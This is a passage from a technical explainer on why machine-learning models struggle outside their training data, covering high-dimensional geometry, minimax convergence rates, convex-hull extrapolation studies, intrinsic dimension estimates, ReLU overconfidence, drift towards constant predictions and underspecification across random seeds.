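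In high dimensions, most of a cube's volume also lies near its surface. The points of a unit cube that are more than 0.05 from its surface form an inner cube with side 0.9 and volume $0.9^d$. The share within 0.05 of the surface is therefore 19% in 2 dimensions, 65% in 10 and over 99.99% in 100. Almost every point in the 100-dimensional cube has an extreme value on at least one measurement.

In high dimensions, new inputs also often fall outside the range of the training data on at least one measurement. With 1,000 training examples, a new draw from the same distribution has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside their range on any given measurement. With 100 independent measurements, the chance of this happening on at least one is about 18%, and with 1,000 measurements it is about 86%.

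### What happens to distances

The squared distance between two random points in the unit cube is a sum of $d$ independent terms, one for each coordinate, each averaging 1/6. By the law of large numbers, when $d$ is large the sum is usually within a small percentage of $d/6$. The distance itself averages about 4.1 in 100 dimensions and 41 in 10,000, while its standard deviation is about 0.24 in both cases. The standard deviation is therefore about 6% of the average distance in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 10,000. This decrease in relative variation is called the *concentration of distances*.

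A common measure of how much an input's distances to the data points differ is its *relative contrast*, which is the distance to the farthest point minus the distance to the nearest, divided by the distance to the nearest. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that this ratio can shrink even if the difference between the two distances grows, as long as the distance to the nearest point grows faster. That distance increases with the dimension, an effect that *Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2010) calls the empty space paradox.

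In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour may therefore be far away and hardly closer than any other point, so a small measurement error can change which point is nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) identifies this loss of contrast as a key reason why similarity search degrades among embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language systems use to represent texts. Methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data face the same difficulty.

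Neighbours can still be meaningful when contrast is low, however. In 10,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two random points in the cube averages about 1,667, with a standard deviation of about 20. Suppose one point is related to the input and its squared distance is 100 lower than this average. That difference is 6% of the total but five times the standard deviation, so the related point will usually be closer to the input than any given unrelated point. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) confirms this in simulations with noisy data. The expected relative contrast fell to zero in every setting it considered, but in some of them the nearest point was still very probably the correct neighbour.

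Nearest-neighbour classifiers also remain reasonably accurate on many real high-dimensional datasets. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) mentions the possible explanation that these data vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions.

### How much data a smooth target needs

The examples so far concern particular methods and distributions. A result from statistics sets a limit for every method. Suppose the target is a function $f$ with numerical values, the labels contain some noise, and the learner knows only that $f$ is smooth. The *minimax rate* describes how fast the best possible learner can reduce its error on the hardest function of that kind. Leaving out constants, the rate for the squared error is

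$$\mathbb{E}\int \big(\hat f_n(x) - f(x)\big)^2\, P(dx) \;\approx\; n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $\hat f_n$ the function the learner returns, and $P$ the distribution of the inputs. The smoothness $s$ is roughly the number of derivatives $f$ has. When $s = 1$, we assume that $f$ changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance between inputs. Stone (1982) proved a rate for the size of the error in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, and squaring it gives the rate above.

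A simple learner shows where the formula comes from when $s$ is at most 1. Divide the space into small cubes with edge $h$, and predict the average label in each. Within a cube, $f$ varies by about $h^s$, which contributes about $h^{2s}$ to the squared error. Each cube has volume $h^d$ and contains about $nh^d$ examples, so noise in the average contributes about $1/(nh^d)$. Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when $h = n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, and both are then $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The error grows with the dimension because cubes with the same edge $h$ have less volume when $d$ is larger, which leaves fewer examples in each cube to average.

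To halve the squared error, the learner needs $2^{(2s+d)/(2s)}$ times as much data. With $s = 1$, this is 2.8 times in one dimension and 64 times in 10. In 100 dimensions the rate is $n^{-2/102} = n^{-1/51}$, so halving the squared error takes $2^{51}$ times the data, or about 2.3 quadrillion times. With greater smoothness, $s = 50$, four times the data would suffice in 100 dimensions, but few people could justify an assumption that strong.

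The rate describes error averaged over the training distribution, so it covers regions of the support that the sample missed and not regions outside the support. The error goes to zero as data accumulate, but far too slowly to be useful. Since no learner can beat this rate, *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) concludes that the only way to get faster convergence is to assume more about the structure of the problem, for instance that the target depends on few features.

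Restricting the hypothesis class can make high dimension much less harmful. Linear rules in 100 dimensions have a VC dimension of 101, so the number of examples that the classic bound requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with dimension when the class can vary separately in every small cube.

### Outside the convex hull

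Many people expect models to be reliable when they interpolate, or predict between known examples, but not when they extrapolate beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests this idea using the *convex hull* of the training set, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under the paper's definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolates otherwise.

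Bárány and Füredi (1988) proved a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of $N$ earlier points tends to zero if $N$ stays below $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion for $d = 100$. The sample must therefore grow exponentially with the dimension for new points to keep falling inside the hull.

A short argument gives an even higher requirement. Let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin. If $x$ is a weighted average of training points, at least one of them, $x_i$, satisfies $x_i \cdot x \ge x \cdot x$, so $x$ lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $x_i$. This ball has a radius of at most one half, so it fills at most $2^{-d}$ of the original volume. The hull lies inside the $N$ smaller balls, which together fill at most $N/2^d$ of the original volume. For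 a million points in 100 dimensions, the chance that a new point falls in the hull is below $10^{-24}$. Balestriero and colleagues also state that the probability tends to one when $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. That half of the theorem can't be right as printed, because the bound $N/2^d$ is still close to zero just above this threshold.

Real images are not uniformly distributed in a ball, so the paper reports experiments on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Each image was reduced to a smaller number of values, either by cropping it to a central patch or by blurring and shrinking it. The experiments then counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. This share dropped exponentially as more values were kept, and was negligible by the largest setting, 147 values, which is only 19%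 of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one.

Balestriero and colleagues found that new images can fall outside the hull of the training images even after a trained network converts them all into features. They randomly selected some of the 512 features computed by a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, between 90% and 95% of test images lay inside the hull, depending on the dataset. With 20 features, the share was 52% for MNIST, 26% for ImageNet and 21% for CIFAR-10. With 30, it was 14%, 1% and 0% respectively, although the ImageNet training set had a million images.

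Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull, and measured how far outside by finding the weighted average of training images closest to each test image. In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. For comparison, two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest pair are 701 apart. The test images were also outside the hull when images were represented by the 64 features that a trained network computed just before its final classification.

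Yousefzadeh describes this as extrapolation to a moderate degree. Random points would lie much farther from the hull than the test images do, so the training and test images are clearly related. But the distance is too large to dismiss as noise, and moving an image onto the hull visibly changes the object in it.

### Accurate outside the hull

If nearly all test images lie outside the hull and models still classify them correctly, then lying outside the hull does not predict failure. By 2021, the best published accuracy was above 99% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Balestriero and colleagues likewise argue that current models extrapolate almost all the time, and that whether an input is inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do on it.

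An input can be outside the hull of the training inputs and still be easy to predict. Suppose the training inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle with radius 1. Their hull is a polygon, and every other point on the circle is outside it, however many training points there are. Yet no point on the circle is more than about 0.003 from a training point, so any target that varies slowly around the circle is easy to learn. New points from the circle are still inside the support, where additional data help.

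The test images come from roughly the same source as the training images, so high accuracy on them is evidence about further images from that source, whether inside or outside the hull. The hull experiments show how sparsely a sample covers the support of its distribution, but they do not test performance outside that support.

They do rule out averaging between training examples as the explanation for correct answers outside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) stresses this point, and also that a model can fit a correctly labelled training set and still do worse than random guessing on new data. Something about images must make extending beyond the hull easier than it would be for arbitrary points. Yousefzadeh reports one sign of this from earlier work with Huang. After reducing MNIST images to 100 dimensions,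 they could predict the label of more than 98.5% of test images by finding which digit's training images had the closest hull.

### Low intrinsic dimension

The usual explanation is that natural data occupy a tiny and orderly part of the input space. Random pixels almost never form a recognisable picture, while a photograph of a dog can change gradually as the dog turns its head or the light fades. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) states the *manifold hypothesis* as the claim that data such as images lie on unknown low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds) within a high-dimensional space. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface, so a curve has intrinsic dimension 1 regardless of the dimension of the space that contains it.

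Researchers estimate it from the distances between data points. On a surface with intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of points within a small radius $r$ of a given point grows as $r^m$, so the distances to successive neighbours increase more slowly when $m$ is large. A standard estimator uses the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

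If the distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested the method on artificial images from a generator with only 10 inputs that could vary, and got estimates near 10. For ImageNet, their estimates were between 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 pixel values.

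To test whether intrinsic dimension determines how much data a network needs, they then generated pictures of two dog breeds and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. They let 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs vary while keeping the image size fixed. Networks needed more examples to reach the same test error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. When they fixed the intrinsic dimension and resized the images, from 16 × 16 pixels up to 256 × 256, the number of examples needed hardly changed. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) finds a similar pattern for models that generate images. With between 1,000 and 10,000 training images, a model did consistently better on data of dimension 10 than on data of dimension 100, and the gap widened slightly as the number of training images grew.

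Researchers disagree about how low the dimension of real images is. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) give the most recent estimates in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They applied several estimators to single classes of images, such as one digit or one animal. They also list earlier results from diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images and so learn the directions in which real images vary.

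| Images | Pixel values | Pope and colleagues, whole collections | Huang and colleagues, single classes | Diffusion-based, single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 12–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) takes the higher figures to show that the neighbour-based method severely underestimates the dimension. Huang and colleagues show how easily that can happen. On artificial data of dimension 70 whose points varied in overall size, an established method estimated about 23, and their corrected version about 67. Evening out the contrast of ImageNet's koala photographs raised the established method's estimate from 25 to 72. A dataset may not even have a single dimension, since *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold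 Hypothesis* (2024) obtained 66 for the digit 1 and 120 for the digit 2.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) treated each text as a cloud of points, one for each vector that a language model computes for the text's words and word fragments. Although these vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, most well-formed texts had an intrinsic dimension between 5 and 15, with scientific prose around 8 and fiction around 10.5. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) compared machine-made variations of one medical text and found between 4 and 32 dimensions, out of 768. These figures describe a single text or its close variants, and the set of all texts may have a much higher dimension.

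It may not form a smooth surface either. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the vectors that four language models assign to their tokens. In all four, the local dimension varied too much for the vectors to lie on one manifold.

New points can still fall outside the hull when the data have low intrinsic dimension. Balestriero and colleagues tested a curve that winds through many dimensions and has intrinsic dimension 1. The number of examples needed to keep new points in the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. For text, Pedashenko and colleagues estimate that their point clouds extend over about 60 dimensions in this flat sense, compared with about 10 locally.

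Low intrinsic dimension improves the rate of learning. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove that if the inputs lie on a surface of dimension $d^*$, a suitably designed neural network trained by gradient descent achieves nearly the minimax rate with $d^*$ in place of $d$. Earlier proofs mostly covered networks with the lowest possible training error, and nobody knows how to compute those networks in practice.

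The improvement is very large but may not be enough. With $s = 1$ and $d^* = 26$, the lowest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet, halving the squared error takes about 16,000 times as much data. With $d^* = 43$, it takes about 6 million times as much. For MNIST, the factor ranges from about 23 at dimension 7 to $2^{77}$ at dimension 152, so it matters greatly which of the disputed estimates is right. If networks learn from realistic amounts of data, their targets probably have further structure beyond lying on a low-dimensional surface.

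### Directions off the surface

The error in Kohler and colleagues' theorem is averaged over the input distribution, which gives no weight to inputs off the surface, so the guarantee does not cover them. For example, suppose each input has two coordinates and the second is zero in all data that the source can produce. A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ can learn $w_1$ from the sample, but $w_2$ affects neither the empirical risk nor the risk. The model's output at an input with $x_2 = 1$ can therefore be any number.

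The same holds for curved surfaces and more flexible models. If a function $g$ equals zero on the surface, then $f$ and $f + g$ agree on every input the source can produce, so no sample from it is enough to choose between them unless the hypothesis class excludes $f + g$. Sensor noise may give the surface a slight thickness, but the data then constrain the model only within it.

The lower the intrinsic dimension, the more of these directions there are. If photographs in ImageNet vary in 43 ways, each photograph has 43 independent directions along the surface and more than 150,000 that leave it. In Pope and colleagues' resizing experiment, the images had at most 128 intrinsic dimensions at every size, while the number of pixel values rose from 768 to 196,608. The larger images needed no more training data for the same test error, but the number of directions leaving the surface rose from at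 least 640 to at least 196,480.

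## What do trained networks do away from their training data?

Training data do not determine a network's output in the many directions that lead off the surface on which the data lie. The output there depends on the network's architecture and training algorithm. Theorems partly describe this behaviour far from the data, but researchers rely on experiments for inputs nearer the data, where most practical failures occur.

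### Confidence far from the data

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and adds a constant, its *bias*. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the unit outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU classifier's confidence, the largest class probability it outputs, arbitrarily close to 1.

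The proof starts from the shape of the function. Suppose we know which units are active for a given input, meaning that they pass on a positive number. The inactive units drop out. The active ones only multiply by fixed weights and add, so the whole network reduces to

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

with one row of $V$ and one entry of $a$ for each class. A function of this form is *affine*. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, because each unit restricts them to one side of a flat boundary. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ such patterns. It therefore divides the input space into finitely many polytopes and is affine on each of them. Convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling do not change this.

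Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Polytopes are convex, which means that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a polytope that it never leaves. From then on the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. These scores, or *logits*, become probabilities through the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If class $k$ has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

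$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{r\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_r)\cdot x \,+\, a_r - a_k}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1. The exceptions are inputs where two classes tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$, and these have zero volume if no two rows of $V$ are identical. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition, unless its output is constant.

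For example, suppose there are two classes, with logits $2a$ and $a$, and that $a$ grows in proportion to the input. The confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2a}}{e^{2a}+e^{a}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

which is 73% at $a=1$, 88% at $a=2$, 99.3% at $a=5$ and 99.995% at $a=10$. The first logit is always twice the second, but softmax depends on the difference between them, and the difference keeps growing. No step of the argument requires any training example nearby.

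A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the example, this changes the confidence to $1/(1+e^{-a/T})$. With $T = 10$, the network reaches 99.3% at $a = 50$ instead of $a = 5$, so its confidence still approaches 100%, but at larger values of $a$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because inputs far from the training data end up with the highest confidence.

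The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be multiplied by an arbitrarily large factor and remain a valid image. Whether the theorem matters for images depends on how much an input must be scaled before the network becomes highly confident.

### Tests on ordinarily trained networks

Hein and colleagues measured this on four image classifiers trained in the standard way, including a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. They generated 10,000 images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied before the network was 99.9% confident. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the permitted maximum, so they also lowered those values to the maximum and checked the confidence again.

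| Training images | Mean confidence on own test images | Mean confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% confidence after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

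The factors are small. The last column matters more in practice because a camera file could contain its images, though they look heavily overexposed. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values in a noise image would be at their maximum. The theorem does not cover these images, yet the networks were highly confident on nearly all of them.

Networks can also be highly confident on less strange inputs. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are animals and vehicles, so images of house numbers are effectively outside the support of its training distribution, and every label a network trained on it can give them is wrong. The network's mean confidence on these images was 0.80, compared with 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test set. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

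Confidence was lower on plain noise than on test images for all four networks, but Hein and colleagues raised the mean to 1.000 for every network by searching for changes to the noise images of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images still did not resemble a digit or an object. Hein and colleagues also propose a change to the training procedure that lowers confidence on noise, and prove that another type of network, based on distances to the training points, has low confidence far from those points.

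### Straight lines outside the training range

The polytope argument shows that a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line along any ray, but not how soon this happens or whether the line is close to the correct answer. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied both questions for networks that predict a number. They defined extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution.

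Their first theorem concerns a two-layer network in an idealised setting, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small training steps. Along each direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a fixed value, coming within $\varepsilon$ of it at a distance proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In the experiments, the outputs of finite networks became linear even faster. Across different depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output just outside the training range.

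This rules out correct extrapolation for most curved targets. Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1 and continues beyond that range with the slope it has at the edge, which is 2. At $x=10$ it outputs 19, but the right answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found that their networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, the networks extrapolated correctly on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

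A ReLU network can fit its training data and still extrapolate wrongly when the target is linear. Suppose the target is $3x$ and all training inputs lie between 1 and 2. The function $3\max(0, x)$ also fits every example, and a ReLU network can represent it with a single unit, but at −1 it gives 0 instead of −3. Ordinary linear regression would recover $3x$ from two noiseless examples, because its hypothesis class contains only straight lines. For ReLU networks, Xu and colleagues prove a stricter condition. The support of the training data must contain a connected set that reaches in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In the idealised setting, the network's predictions for a linear target then become correct everywhere as the sample grows. In their experiments, the error was small when the data covered all directions and much larger when one input was constant or some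 inputs took only one sign.

In the second theorem, a network predicts correctly in regions outside the support. These regions are still part of the disagreement region, since a ReLU network could fit the same data and bend just outside the cube. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, does not produce such a function in this setting. The network's predictions are therefore correct because the target matches the learner's inductive bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same condition may explain some failures on real images. If all camels in a collection stand in deserts, the data lack certain combinations of features, much as they lack certain directions in the theorem.

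Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theorem is about ReLU and may not carry over to the smooth functions that many networks now use instead. They measured a network that uses one of these functions, GELU, and found that it diverged from a curved target on both sides. GELU's shape suggests that the network would diverge on only one side and flatten out on the other, because the function approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other.

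Rocha and colleagues also show that extra data have a different effect within the training range, where they reduce the error. They trained networks with 12 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs from −3 to 3. The error inside this range was 0.399 with five evenly spaced examples and 0.052 with 150. The number of bends available to the network was the same throughout, and the extra examples mainly helped to place them. They could not help to place bends beyond 3, where there were no examples.

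### Drift towards a constant guess

If outputs keep growing along rays, one might expect networks to give extreme answers to any sufficiently unfamiliar input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report something closer to the opposite. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the *optimal constant solution*, the best guess for someone who knows the training labels but cannot look at the input:

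$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(c, y_i)$$

For squared loss, the constant prediction that minimises training loss is the average label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For this loss, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, so a classifier with ten equally common classes would give each of them 10%.

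The experiments used eight training sets, most of them made up of images and one of product reviews. Kang and colleagues tested each network on several shifted versions of its data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches, or skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant. Kang and colleagues note that the classifier could also score well on a subset of the training data in which one feature is especially common, so a high score does not show that a test set lies outside the support.

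Some of the networks predicted a mean and a variance, and their predicted variance rose as the shift increased. That fits drift to the constant guess, which has a large variance, but not a general shrinking of outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The two explanations would look the same for a classifier with balanced classes.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. When the network processes training inputs, the values reaching a layer mostly lie along the few directions to which its weights respond strongly. Values from unfamiliar inputs lie along those directions less often, so the signal weakens from layer to layer and the biases, which do not depend on the input, come to dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant. They saw the signal weaken in small networks for MNIST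 and CIFAR-10 and in a larger one for ImageNet.

A designer has some control over the constant guess, because it depends on the loss. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each answer, where a correct class earned 1 point, a wrong class lost 4 and declining to answer earned 0. With ten balanced classes, the average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so the best constant guess is to decline. These networks declined more often as the shift grew, while standard classifiers almost never did.

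The drift has known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a network, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. In networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, predictions moved towards the constant as the image became more blurred, but away from it as speckled noise increased. The noise raised the predicted ages, possibly because the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

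The evidence from text is also weaker than the list of datasets suggests. The study's only transformer (the type of network behind current language models) was DistilBERT, a small model that classified the reviews. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that DistilBERT had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would produce some drift even if the new reviewers made no difference.

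### How both results can be true

The confidence theorem describes what happens as one input is scaled up without limit. The inputs in Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, have bounded pixel values and differ from the training data mainly in their pattern, and their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. In the networks their theory covers, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, apart from a final bias. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce a very weak signal at its normal brightness but high confidence when scaled up.

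Suppose a noise image gives two classes logits that differ by 0.05. The confidence is then 51%, which is close to a constant guess. A confidence of 99.9% requires a difference of about 6.9, which a network with no biases reaches when the image is 138 times as bright. The logit difference grows linearly along the whole ray, as in Xu and colleagues' results, but with a small slope.

Hein and colleagues' measurements show both patterns. The CIFAR-10 network was less confident on street numbers than on its own test images, so it moved towards the constant, but its confidence was still 80%, compared with 10% for the constant. Its confidence on smoothed noise was 82.5%, higher than on any of the four other collections of real images they tried, although noise surely resembles the training photographs less. Average confidence can therefore fall while the network still makes many confident errors.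 Even if a network drifted all the way to the constant, it would only become suitably unsure of its answer, since a constant guess ignores what is in the image.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Most inputs that cause trouble in use, such as the second hospital's scans from an unusual scanner, are much closer to the training data than scaled noise is. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether real training procedures leave a model's behaviour on such inputs to chance. They call a procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs.

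D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, which depends on a transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A rate of 0.2 per day could come from $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, or from $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. They fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ used in the fitting.

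For neural networks, they trained the same architecture on the same data many times, changing only the *random seed*, which determines arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, then ran stress tests on inputs that differed from the training data in a specific way. If every model had learned the same misleading pattern from the training data, all of them should have lost about the same accuracy. A wide spread in those losses would mean that the training data had not determined how the models would treat the new inputs.

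Their first domain was image classification. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also adapted BiT, a larger network that others had trained on 300 million images, to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

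| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, random variation in which images a model gets right would produce a spread of only about 0.2 percentage points. Held-out accuracy was also little help in identifying the copies that performed better on corrupted images, because the correlations were weak and compatible with zero. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet test images. For BiT, the figures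 were 25% and 6%.

The table also shows that the random seed explains part of the variation in failures but little of their average size. Pixelation cut the accuracy of every copy of ResNet-50 from about 76% to roughly 20%. The differences between seeds are modest by comparison, and they are smaller still on ObjectNet. Most of the loss was common to all copies, so it must come from something they share, such as the architecture, the training images or the difficulty of the new task.

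In language processing, the seed had a larger effect relative to the quantity being measured. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to each of several tasks, giving 100 models per task. In one task, the model had to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and every model's accuracy on the standard test was between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences about people in various professions, worded so that the answer was clear whatever the pronoun's gender. The researchers measured how much each model's answers changed with the gender and correlated this with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the seed.

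A model's standard accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance on gender, so a developer could not have picked a less biased model from test scores. Models could score well without using the stereotype. Models adapted from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another, so the random seed used in the original training still mattered after the models had learned the new task.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training data, so these images were clearly outside the support. Accuracy varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set. The relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same in two of the copies for each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different for the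 new one. A hospital would install only one copy, and testing it on images from the familiar cameras would not show how it behaves on images from the new one. A similar test of skin-condition classifiers, split by skin type, was less conclusive. Only one skin type showed variation between copies that was hard to explain by chance, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

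### Searching for alternative models

Retraining with different random seeds finds only the models that the training procedure tends to return, so it can miss others that fit the data equally well. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for these other models by training several at once on the same data and adding a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in the input.

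With that penalty alone, many of the differences between models were useless, because models can differ off the data surface and still agree on every natural image. Teney and colleagues therefore also penalised sensitivity to changes that lead off an estimate of that surface, so that the models had to differ in ways that could affect realistic images.

Teney and colleagues first tried the method on collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a street number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture belonged to one of two classes. In training, all four always indicated the same label, so any one of them was enough to predict it. Collages in which they indicate different labels lie outside the support, like the photos with a yellow corner pixel. The team then made four test sets. In each set, only one of the pictures determined the correct label, and the other three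 were random.

Ordinary training found only one of the four solutions. The model scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit determined the label and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the other three cases. Eight models were then trained with the two penalties, and each was trained further. One of them reached 90.9% on street numbers, one reached 81.4% on clothing and one reached 67.4% on vehicles, all close to the scores of models trained directly for each case. The training data supported all four solutions, but ordinary training strongly favoured the one that used the simplest picture, and repeating it with new seeds would hardly have revealed the others.

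The medical benchmark Camelyon17 gave a similar result. It consists of microscope images of tissue, with or without a tumour, and its test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Its creators had already found that accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely with the random seed. Teney and colleagues kept one of their trained networks fixed and retrained only its final step, which turns the network's features into a label. With ordinary training, accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4% and barely changed between seeds. When they trained 12 models to differ from one another, the best reached 81.6% on average. The fixed network already contained the features needed for higher accuracy, but ordinary training of the final step did not use them.

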